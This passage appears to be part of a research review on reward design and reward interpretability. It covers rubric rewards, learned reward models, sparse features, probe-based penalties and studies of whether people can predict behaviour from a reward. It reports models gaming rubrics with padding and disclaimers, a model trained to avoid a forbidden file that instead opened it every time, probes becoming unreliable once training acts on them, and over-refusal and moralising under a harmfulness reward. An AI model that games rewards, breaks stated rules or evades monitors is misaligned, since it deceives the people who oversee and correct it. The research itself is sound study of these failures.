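Criteria that required a fact, a disclaimer or a style made up 90.2 per cent of the reward's weight. Criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content made up 8.6 per cent, so a response could fail all of them and still score above 90 out of 100. During training, the share of required items that responses included rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, which raised the reward by about 13 points. The share of penalty criteria that responses passed fell by two percentage points, which lowered it by about 0.2 points. Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

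Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong, so other rubrics are likely to have this imbalance too. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational. They didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each configuration only once.

The 78.4 per cent figure may also overstate the decline. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer, so it was likely to mark down long responses. The disagreement was much smaller on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding mistakes. The panel preferred the original model on about 57 per cent of the HealthBench prompts with a clear winner, and the average overall rating fell by only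 0.24.

### Proposed remedies

A developer can limit the damage by stopping training at the right time, but can't identify that time from the training reward, which keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten responses, and measure how likely it would be to write the same responses without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked.

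In the same test, the original medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weaker judge raised the score without the rubric to only 0.38. The original model could already satisfy most criteria when it was shown them, but users don't supply a rubric with their questions.

Other remedies change the rubric or how training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model "never optimizes the same rubric twice", as *RubricArmor* (2026) puts it. This should make a single badly worded criterion harder to exploit. It seems less suited to the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because if a rubric mostly rewards inclusion, a random part of it usually will too. *RubricArmor* instead repairs defects in the rubric before training. Mahmoud and colleagues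 suggest testing different weights, more criteria for specific faults, and rubrics that developers update as the model changes.

Remedies are hard to test when nobody knows which weaknesses a judge has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore add known biases to a judge. They can then see when a model starts to exploit a bias, study how easily it finds different ones, and test whether an automated monitor can detect when exploitation starts from training logs.

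### The judge and the weights

Even with a well-designed rubric, a neural network decides each score. A reader knows that a response lost points for overstating certainty, but not what the judge counts as overstatement. Yang and colleagues also list general biases in judges, including a bias towards long responses and a sensitivity to the order in which responses appear. Gaebler and colleagues published the reasons that the judges in their study wrote for each score. These reasons help people find mistakes, but a plausible reason doesn't prove that the judge would score a similar response the same way.

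Overlapping criteria make the weights harder to interpret. Suppose "answers the question" and "serves the user's goal" get the same score in every response used for fitting. Only the sum of their weights then affects the ranking, so weights of 1 and 1 fit as well as 5 and −3. The second pair appears to penalize serving the user's goal, and it would do so if training produced responses that scored differently on the two criteria. A positive weight on sycophancy could likewise come from its overlap with something the model actually preferred.

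Gaebler and colleagues reviewed their rubric for overlap. They also fitted a version that, except on the two political criteria, allowed only positive weights on good behaviours and only negative weights on bad ones. The results were similar. This constraint rules out a weight of −3 on a good behaviour, but it can't determine how to divide credit between two overlapping criteria.

### Bonuses for length and format

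Developers often add separate rewards for length, format or style. Yang and colleagues classify these as reward shaping and warn that each addition gives the model something new to exploit. By their definition, shaping shouldn't substantially change the best policy, but a length bonus can.

Potential-based shaping can't produce such a bonus, because without discounting it adds the same total to every response to a given prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the developer subtracts 0.001 for every token beyond 1,000. A correct answer of 2,500 tokens earns −0.5, while a wrong answer of 900 tokens earns 0. If users want short answers, the penalty belongs in the base reward, where its size should reflect how much brevity matters compared with correctness.

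A rubric can contain such bonuses too. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria for style and communication carried 11.3 per cent of the weight and safety disclaimers carried 8.4 per cent. Disclaimers rose the most of any category, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Criteria that required the judge to check whether claims were true carried 3.6 per cent of the weight and rose from 36.2 to 39.1 per cent. A developer who reported disclaimers and truth checks separately would see that the model was learning to add disclaimers much faster than it was learning to be accurate.

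## The case for learning a reward and inspecting it afterwards

A rubric only works if someone can say in advance what a good response contains. When nobody can, the alternative is to fit a reward model to people's judgements or demonstrations, then examine it for mistakes. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made an early case for such checks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, and believed they were the first to apply tools for interpreting neural networks to a reward function.

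Michaud and colleagues' main argument is that an objective is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict the destination without being able to predict the turns. They expect the difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable, because the agents' methods will grow more complex much faster than people's objectives do.

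Examining the reward also helps show whether an agent's bad behaviour comes from the reward or from a failure to learn. Jenner and Gleave add that training an agent for every candidate reward takes a lot of compute and would have to be repeated for each new environment.

The argument assumes that people can find the objective inside the network. An objective that takes one sentence to state may be spread over billions of weights, and the network may have learned a different objective from the one people intended. Reward trees like those of Bewley and Lecue avoid this difficulty because people can read them directly, but inspecting a neural reward depends on how good the interpretability tools are.

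### Rewards that depended on the wrong pixels

Michaud and colleagues used three tools to inspect rewards that take images as input. A saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the reward would change if that pixel changed slightly. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when one region of the image is blurred. Counterfactual inputs are images made by hand to test a guess about what the reward depends on.

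In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners of a small grid. The correct reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. Calculating it requires an image from before the move, to show where the goal is, and one from after, to show whether the agent is there. But the saliency maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the learned reward was 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. This rule works in the original grid because an agent standing on the goal hides it. They then tested the guess with images that the original task would never produce.

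| Hand-made image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal in the grid | 0 | About 1 |
| Agent on one of two goals | 1 | About 0 |
| Agent on one of many goals | 1 | Negative |

Agents trained on this faulty reward nevertheless did almost as well as agents trained on the correct one, even in a grid with two goals. The learned reward was slightly negative with both goals visible and rose to about zero when the agent covered one, which is probably why the agent still learned to reach goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that erased all the goals, because the agent would head for that object and never earn any true reward.

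They found a similar fault in a reward fitted to the Atari game Seaquest. The learned reward depended most on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the game's actual reward. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, and the learned reward depended on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but an agent trained on the noisy reward still performed fairly well.

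These faults arose even though Michaud and colleagues fitted the rewards to exact scores instead of inconsistent human judgements. The tools revealed real mistakes in the formula but couldn't show which ones would change an agent's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues concluded that rewards might need their own interpretation methods.

### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Jenner and Gleave designed their 2022 method for rewards. It looks for the simplest reward that differs from the original only by potential-based shaping. They give each state an adjustable potential and search for the values that bring most rewards close to zero or, in a second version, keep rewards steady from one step to the next. The search needs only the reward's outputs, so it works on any kind of network.

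The method worked well on hand-made rewards. Besides the single-goal grid, Jenner and Gleave tried a grid that rewarded the agent for following a diagonal path. They hid this pattern under three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and the search recovered something close to it each time. The method worked less well on learned rewards. Simplifying a reward learned from comparisons made the goal somewhat clearer, but the map was still noisy. A reward learned from demonstrations was even further from the true one.

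The leftover noise is useful evidence, as the five-cell corridor shows. Suppose there is no discounting and the true reward is zero for every move between the middle cells. If the learned reward gives +0.3 for a step forward and −0.3 for a step back, the search can turn both into zeros with a potential that rises by 0.3 per cell. If the step back gets −0.1 instead, a step forward and back gives a total of 0.2. Potential-based shaping adds nothing to a round trip, so no choice of potential can change that total, and the learned reward does give a positive return for pacing back and forth.

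Noise could also remain because the search failed to find the right potential. Jenner and Gleave checked this in mountain car, a standard task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The task has too many possible moves to draw a map, so they plotted the reward over time while an expert drove. They simplified two rewards learned from artificial preferences, one based on the true reward and the other on a shaped version of it. Both curves became simpler, especially the second, but some noise remained. When they shaped the true reward directly and ran the same search, the curve was clean. The search could therefore remove shaping from an otherwise correct reward, so the remaining noise was probably error in the learned rewards.

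An error that survives simplification can change the best policy in some environment, but it may be harmless in the one that matters. Jenner and Gleave also warn that an agent may learn different behaviour from the original reward than from the simplified one, because shaping affects how easily the agent finds the best policy.

The method helps little with chatbot reward models, which usually score only the finished response and so contain almost no shaping to remove. Later researchers had to look inside the models or test their scores on a large scale.

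### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on a public leaderboard. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

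In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, "love" 4.34 and "Love" 4.28, so capital letters alone changed the score. Words for murder and rape were near the bottom, as one would hope. But "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "pathologist". Across the models, Christian and colleagues found that references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people scored too low compared with ratings internet users had given the same concepts. They suggest this may be a side effect of training against harmful text, in which such words are common.

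The reward models also overvalued frequent tokens, and rewording the question could reverse some patterns. Models trained for similar purposes, including some from the same developer, ranked the answers very differently. A developer who swaps one reward model for another may therefore change the objective, even if the two have similar benchmark scores.

One-word answers are unlike the long responses these models were trained to score, so a low score for one word doesn't show that a model would give a low score to a sensible paragraph containing it. Christian and colleagues partly address this by searching automatically for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens, where they found similar biases. The test is most useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for, but it doesn't explain why a model scores some answers highly.

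### Splitting a score into named features

At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers are rarely interpretable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. These features often correspond to recognisable topics or styles. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for safety-related features in an existing reward model.

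Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, go further and calculate the reward from the features alone:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each z is the strength of one feature in the response, and each w is that feature's weight. The reward model uses the first half of a Llama 3 model with the autoencoder attached, and is trained on ordinary preference data. In the eight-billion-parameter version, M is 65,536, but at most 192 features are active for any one response.

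GPT-4o names the features by looking at texts that activate them. One feature with a small positive weight is labelled "calculations and programming", and its examples include a chemistry answer and a remark about reusable code. A developer can change what the model rewards by editing a feature's weight, which affects only responses in which that feature is active. Zhang and colleagues edited the weights of some safety features and shifted the scores in the target dataset with little change elsewhere. They also report better results than conventional reward models on a standard benchmark.

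The formula is a weighted sum, like a rubric's, but nobody wrote the criteria. Checking one score may mean reading up to 192 labels, each a language model's summary of a few examples. A reader can't tell from the label "calculations and programming" whether the feature also responds to numbers in a recipe.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) starts from concepts that people have named, such as helpfulness and correctness. The model predicts these concepts before it predicts which response people prefer. Labelling every concept for every pair of responses would be too expensive, so the method selects the labels likely to be most informative. People know what each concept is supposed to mean, but the reward can only use concepts that someone thought to include, which gives up part of the original reason for learning a reward.

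### Two ways to find the important parts

Researchers can also study a reward model without rebuilding it. In most reward models, the last step multiplies the final activations h by a fixed list of weights w:

r = w · h + b

where b is a constant. Each block of the network adds something to h, so one can calculate exactly how much each block contributes to the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library built on this fact and tests it on two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, with about 695 pairs of responses each.

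By this calculation, most of the score comes from the end of the network. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. To test whether these blocks also had the largest effect on the score, Nadaf took one block's activity from the worse response, inserted it while the model was processing the better one, and measured how much the score changed.

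The two methods gave conflicting results. For one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.6 points, the most of any block, but replacing its activity barely changed the score. Replacing the activity of the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can make up for a change near the end, while everything later depends on the first blocks.

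Three pairs per model are too few to estimate these correlations well. A 30-point change is also nearly five times the average difference between good and bad responses on such prompts, so the replacement may have produced activity that no real text would cause. But even a few clear disagreements show that an exact breakdown of a score can mislead someone who wants to know what would change it.

Nadaf's tests of named concepts are a second reason for caution. He built a direction for each concept by comparing activations for contrasting texts. He then measured how closely the direction matched the reward weights and how the score changed when he added the direction to the activations. He also scored a few pairs of responses that differed in a quality similar to the concept. The table gives four of the results for Skywork.

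| Concept | Match with reward weights | Change in score per unit added | Result for pairs of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.34 | +1.00 | Sycophantic version scored lower |
| Verbosity | 0.32 | +0.91 | Longer version scored lower |
| Confidence | 0.26 | +0.77 | More confident version scored lower |
| Hedging | 0.25 | +0.71 | Not tested |

The directions suggest that Skywork rewards agreement, verbosity and confidence, but the pairs of responses suggest the opposite for all three. The directions also suggest that it rewards confidence and hedging about equally, although those two qualities are nearly opposites. All four directions may share some other quality that Skywork rewards. The pair tests used only two or three pairs each, too few to settle the question. The third column doesn't independently confirm the second, because its values are always about 2.9 times as large, which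 is roughly what the formula predicts if the added direction reaches the final step almost unchanged.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

If researchers can measure an unwanted concept inside a model, they can also put it in the reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use the rule

r′ = r − λs

where s is the measured strength of the concept in a response and λ sets the size of the penalty. The measurement can come from a sparse autoencoder feature, a direction, or a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations. A negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus.

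They derive the effect from a standard result. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, and with a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀ × exp(r / β)

where π₀ is its original probability. Subtracting λs therefore multiplies this quantity by exp(−λs/β). With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, a response with a concept score of 1 becomes about a seventh as likely, compared with an equally good response that scores 0. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping, but its purpose is to change which responses are best. It is a correction to the base reward, like Osei's penalty for hiding dirt under rugs, and policy invariance gives it no protection.

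To decide what to correct, they look for features that differ between the preferred and rejected responses in a dataset, and predict that training will strengthen the features of the preferred ones. They tested this on Dolci, an open preference dataset. The predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how features changed after training across the whole dataset, and 58 per cent for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt. They found, for example, that some preferred responses complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe.

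Subtracting or adding a measured concept worked best when the data contained a clear signal. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method tested that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It did little to reduce sycophancy, which the model already showed before this stage of training. Larger penalties reduced the model's general ability without making it much less sycophantic.

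### A penalty for opening the forbidden file

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried a similar penalty during sustained reinforcement learning. A nine-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was told not to open. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and less after that.

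With the task reward alone, the model went from opening the file in about 15 per cent of attempts to opening it in 100 per cent within ten training updates. Fel and colleagues then subtracted from the reward a score based on activity that distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones. The model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles without it. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the model had not trained on chess.

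The penalty applied only to the file. In the number puzzles, the target was always the lowest number in the range, and a model that noticed this could earn the full reward without opening anything. Fel and colleagues count such a solution as honest, so the high success rate doesn't show how often the model worked out the target the way a person reading the task would expect.

In another experiment, the reward was based only on a measure of harmfulness, apart from a restraint that kept each model close to its earlier behaviour. Training on this reward reduced scores on a test of harmful answers from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests. In longer runs, answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which correctly received low harmfulness scores but were useless to the person asking.

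Training on a measurement can also make the measurement less reliable. In the number puzzles, the original probe correctly classified 98 per cent of held-out examples before training. When training could directly adjust the activations that the probe read, accuracy fell to 57 per cent, close to guessing. When training used the probe's score only as a number, accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. A newly fitted probe reached 97 to 98 per cent in every case, so the activations still contained information that the original probe no longer detected. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether monitoring will work as well in the largest models and training runs.

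### What the name of a direction tells a reader

The rule r′ = r − λs is easy to read, and researchers can give s a plain name such as "sycophancy". But the name describes the examples they used to find the direction, and the experiments show how far the name can differ from what the direction measures in new responses.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this with text formatting, which a program can count exactly. They tried to reduce one habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables. Penalties based on a linear probe for one habit also reduced the others, so a probe labelled "bold" effectively detected decorated text in general. Penalties based on sparse autoencoder features were more specific but had less effect, possibly because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which bold text appears.

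The sycophancy direction that Fel and colleagues used is a harder case. They wanted to stop a model from becoming more sycophantic while it learned from preference data in which a language model judged less than 1 per cent of responses to be sycophantic. Subtracting a score from individual responses didn't help. Penalizing the model for relying on the direction when it preferred one response to another kept sycophancy at its earlier level and preserved most of the gains from training. Yet the words that activated the direction most strongly looked much like those for a random direction. A language model that described these words without being told where they came from mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries, so nobody could have identified the direction as sycophancy by inspecting it.

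A term like this is interpretable in a limited sense. A reader can tell what the researchers meant to penalise and how heavily, and can check whether the penalty had the intended effect. But the reader can't check an individual score against a written criterion and dispute it, as they could with a rubric, because a direction is just a list of thousands of numbers.

Readers have more reason to trust a direction's name when researchers publish the examples used to find the direction, its accuracy on new responses and its effect on related behaviour. Researchers also need to repeat these tests after training, with a new probe and a separate measure of behaviour, because the original score may no longer measure the same thing. Outsiders can do this only for models whose weights are public. Nadaf notes that they cannot use any tool of this kind on the reward models inside the leading companies.

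## Can people predict behaviour from a reward they can read?

Short formulas, sparse tables and named criteria are all supposed to help people predict what an agent will do, but few researchers have tested whether they help. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with rewards made of only four numbers, which are readable by almost any definition.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train an agent on a version of the Hungry-Thirsty task. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and most were doctoral students. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. An episode lasted 200 steps, and the agent's score was the number of steps it spent without hunger. Food and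 water could appear in any two corners of the grid, so a good reward had to work for all 12 layouts.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating a near-optimal policy for it and comparing that policy's score with the best policy's score for the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83 per cent) passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53 per cent of the experts had written a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in the harder layouts. The check didn't depend on how well an agent learned, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped.

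Two of the rewards that failed show how easy the mistake is to make.

| State of the agent | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both give the most reward to the best state and the least to the worst. Participant A explained the choice this way, and added that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. But the optimal policy for A's reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

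Participant B's reward works when the food is close. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the food can be nine steps from the water. An agent that waits at the water gets 0.5 on most steps. If it sets out to eat, it has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again within nine steps (1 − 0.9⁹), and then it gets −0.05 a step until it returns to the water. The agent therefore gets more reward by waiting. The reward that Singh and colleagues found by search avoids this problem because it gives a small penalty for being hungry even when the agent isn't thirsty.

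Like Participant A, 83 per cent of participants ranked the states by how desirable they were and didn't add up the reward an agent would collect over time. Only 30 per cent mentioned accumulation, and noticing it did not always prevent mistakes. Participant B said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward with that fault.

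The experts were writing rewards, not interpreting someone else's, but a person who judges each number separately will probably make the same mistake when reading a reward, as with the approach rule in the corridor.

### The same numbers with a different learner

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, in which a reward works well with one learning algorithm or setting but badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed at least the easier layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted, meaning one of their earlier rewards did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

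The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 extra hunger-free steps over 5,000 training episodes. That is only four steps per episode, and participants had tried about four rewards each, so there were many chances to cross it. But some differences were much larger. One participant tried a reward that averaged about 28 hunger-free steps per episode with one of the algorithms, then submitted another that averaged 0.2.

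Their computer experiments are stronger evidence. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.07, where 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. Changing the learning rate gave 0.11. Comparisons between four algorithms on 107 rewards gave values from −0.08 to 0.25.

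One of these rewards, which anyone could memorise in a few seconds, gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with a discount factor of 0.8 accumulated an average of 87,000 to 102,000 hunger-free steps over training, compared with 5,000 to 20,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. Predicting what a trained agent will do therefore requires knowing more than its reward, though these totals don't show that the best policy changed, because they combine how fast the agents learned with how well they performed by the end.

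Nearly all participants (97 per cent) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward. This may be more reasonable than it looks, because Booth and colleagues offered a $10 bonus for the agents with the highest cumulative performance, which probably favours fast learning. The study covers a single small task, and practitioners with more than an hour might catch more of their mistakes. But trial and error is common outside the laboratory. In a separate survey, 92 per cent of 24 experts had used it for their most recent reward, as had all the driving teams who described their methods to Knox and colleagues.

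### A score for agreement with people

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested readers more directly in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task, along with video clips of 12 trajectories ranked by an expert, and asked which reward better matched the expert's preferences. The researchers then checked which reward produced better agents, averaging over three algorithms and a range of settings.

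Given only the rewards and the ranked clips, participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. More than half of them did no better than guessing. One found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen", but that participant and two others made no mistakes, so the task was possible.

In other rounds, participants also saw a number for each reward, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It uses a version of Kendall's tau to compare a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return:

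σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The items can also be gambles over trajectories. For example, Knox's driving reward of 10, 0 and −50 ranks five of six pairs as a cautious person would, but ranks a 10 per cent risk of crashing above staying parked, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

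The corridor shows how different kinds of fault affect the coefficient. Suppose the designer ranks four agents in the order of the columns below. The last agent pushes against the left-hand wall until the episode is cut off after 100 steps.

| Rule (no discounting) | Direct | One detour | Ten detours | Never leaves | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | −4 | −6 | −24 | −100 | 1 |
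| +1 on arrival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| +1 for a step towards the goal | 4 | 5 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The arrival rule loses points because it ties the three agents that arrive. The approach rule ranks those three in reverse order, so it gets three pairs wrong, and these cancel out the three pairs it gets right.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged in tasks that never end, if the trajectories being compared have the same distribution of starting states. A shaped reward that is hard to read therefore gets the same score as the simple reward it was built from, because the coefficient measures what a reward favours and not how easy it is to read.

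When participants had the coefficient, they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised this only to 95 per cent. They also rated the work as easier, at 1.96 on a seven-point workload scale compared with 3.19. They took about half as long, but that difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time an expert needs to rank the trajectories.

The 93 per cent doesn't show that participants became better at predicting behaviour, because anyone who saw two coefficients could pick the reward with the higher one. Muslimani and colleagues also generated the "expert" ranking from the number of hunger-free steps, the same measure they used to decide which reward trained better agents. A real expert's ranking may be less reliable. The study does show that practitioners make better choices when a calculation replaces their own reading of the reward.

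In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners set the weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, in which an agent must land a spacecraft between two flags, and the reward had eight weighted terms. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips by eye. All 11 participants could see each clip's return under the current weights, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

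Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five participants, who did not have the coefficient. Success rates varied a lot between participants. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. All five could see the descriptions of the terms, the weights and the returns.

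The coefficient didn't make the work quick. Participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

### Explaining a reward to people

If people can't work out the behaviour from the formula, a designer might explain the reward another way. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide the options into two groups. Some explanations describe all the terms and weights, only the most important ones, or broader concepts that combine them. Others show behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories, the agent's choices in critical situations, or how much each term contributes to the value of an action.

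They also propose four tests of whether a person has understood. Two test understanding of the formula, by having the person describe what matters to the robot in their own words, or pick the relevant terms from a list and rank their weights. The other two test understanding of behaviour, by having the person choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate what they think the robot should do. A study that used only the first two tests could miss someone who names every term of a reward correctly but still demonstrates the wrong behaviour.

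The score for a demonstration is

1 − (R* − R) / R*

where R* is the best possible return and R is the return of the person's demonstration. This works when returns are positive. Under the time rule in the corridor, the best return is −4 and a dawdling demonstration earns −6, which gives a score of 1.5, higher than the 1 for a perfect demonstration. Anyone using the test on a reward made of penalties would have to rescale it first.

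Sanneman and Shah expected describing the formula to work better for simple tasks and showing behaviour to work better for complex ones. Their later experiments, in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of techniques. People had more trouble understanding rewards with more terms, but showing them the reward directly was effective at each level of complexity. This is more encouraging for readable rewards than the Hungry-Thirsty results, but the two are compatible, because people can still make many mistakes even when the formula is the best explanation available.

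*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* studied 124 non-experts as they watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, another saw bars that broke down the reward it expected from each action by type, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. The bars were therefore not enough by themselves, even though they showed rewards already added up, a step that Booth's participants neglected.

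### What a simpler reward leaves out

Predictions can also fail because optimisation finds behaviour that nobody thought to check. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of learned behaviour that surprised the researchers involved, including a game-playing agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to fake success. They selected surprising cases, so the collection can't show how often predictions fail. A mathematical result gives a more general reason to expect problems when a designer simplifies a reward.

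Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite ways. In symbols, policies π and π′ exist such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If one reward is the true objective and the other is a proxy for it, moving from one policy to the other improves the proxy and makes the true outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

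Their main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial, they must be equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the set in the same order. A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same expected return, as a constant reward does in a task that never ends. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone, because that set contains an open set.

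In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy creates some ties and breaks others but never reverses the owner's ranking.

This changes when policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The first policy scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but their values to the owner are 1 and 1.9. Because the designer left the kitchen out of the proxy, choosing the first policy over the second raises the proxy score by 0.1 but lowers the value to the owner by 0.9.

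The same thing happens in general because expected return is a sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. When an agent can adjust these frequencies slightly in any feasible direction, some adjustment will raise expected return under one reward and lower it under the other, unless the two rewards agree about every direction. This is still true if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain an open set of policies in which these small adjustments are possible.

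Removing potential-based shaping, as Jenner and Gleave do, gives an equivalent reward, so the theorem does not rule out this way of making a reward readable. Leaving out terms that matter, or rounding weights to make them easy to remember, usually gives a hackable reward. The sparse rewards that Devidze and colleagues designed fall in between. The best policies for these rewards are also best for the base reward, but a sparse reward and the base reward may rank other policies differently, so an agent that is still learning can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

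The theorem also limits what a high Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can establish. A coefficient of 1 on a dozen trajectories means only that the reward ranks those trajectories the same way the person does. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, every reward has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable on the set but not equivalent to the original reward. The reward's ranking can therefore match the person's on a finite list without matching it elsewhere.

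Whether this should worry a designer depends on which policies training reaches. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts a pair of policies even if the difference is tiny or no agent would move from one to the other. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and mention an experiment by Pan and co-authors in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. A simple proxy may work well for a weak agent or a short training run, but the theorem means that a designer can't rely on simplicity itself as protection.

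### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even if the reward is readable, complete and correct, a prediction based on it can still fail. During training, the agent receives only the reward's numerical values in the situations it meets, not the rule that produces them, and more than one goal may fit those values.

The time rule in the corridor gives −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. If the goal is at the right-hand end in every training episode, an agent that has learned to go right and one that has learned to find the goal both earn −4 from the usual starting point. That is the best possible return, so training favours neither agent. When someone moves the goal to the left-hand end, the agent that learned to go right walks to the right-hand wall and stays there, losing a point per step.

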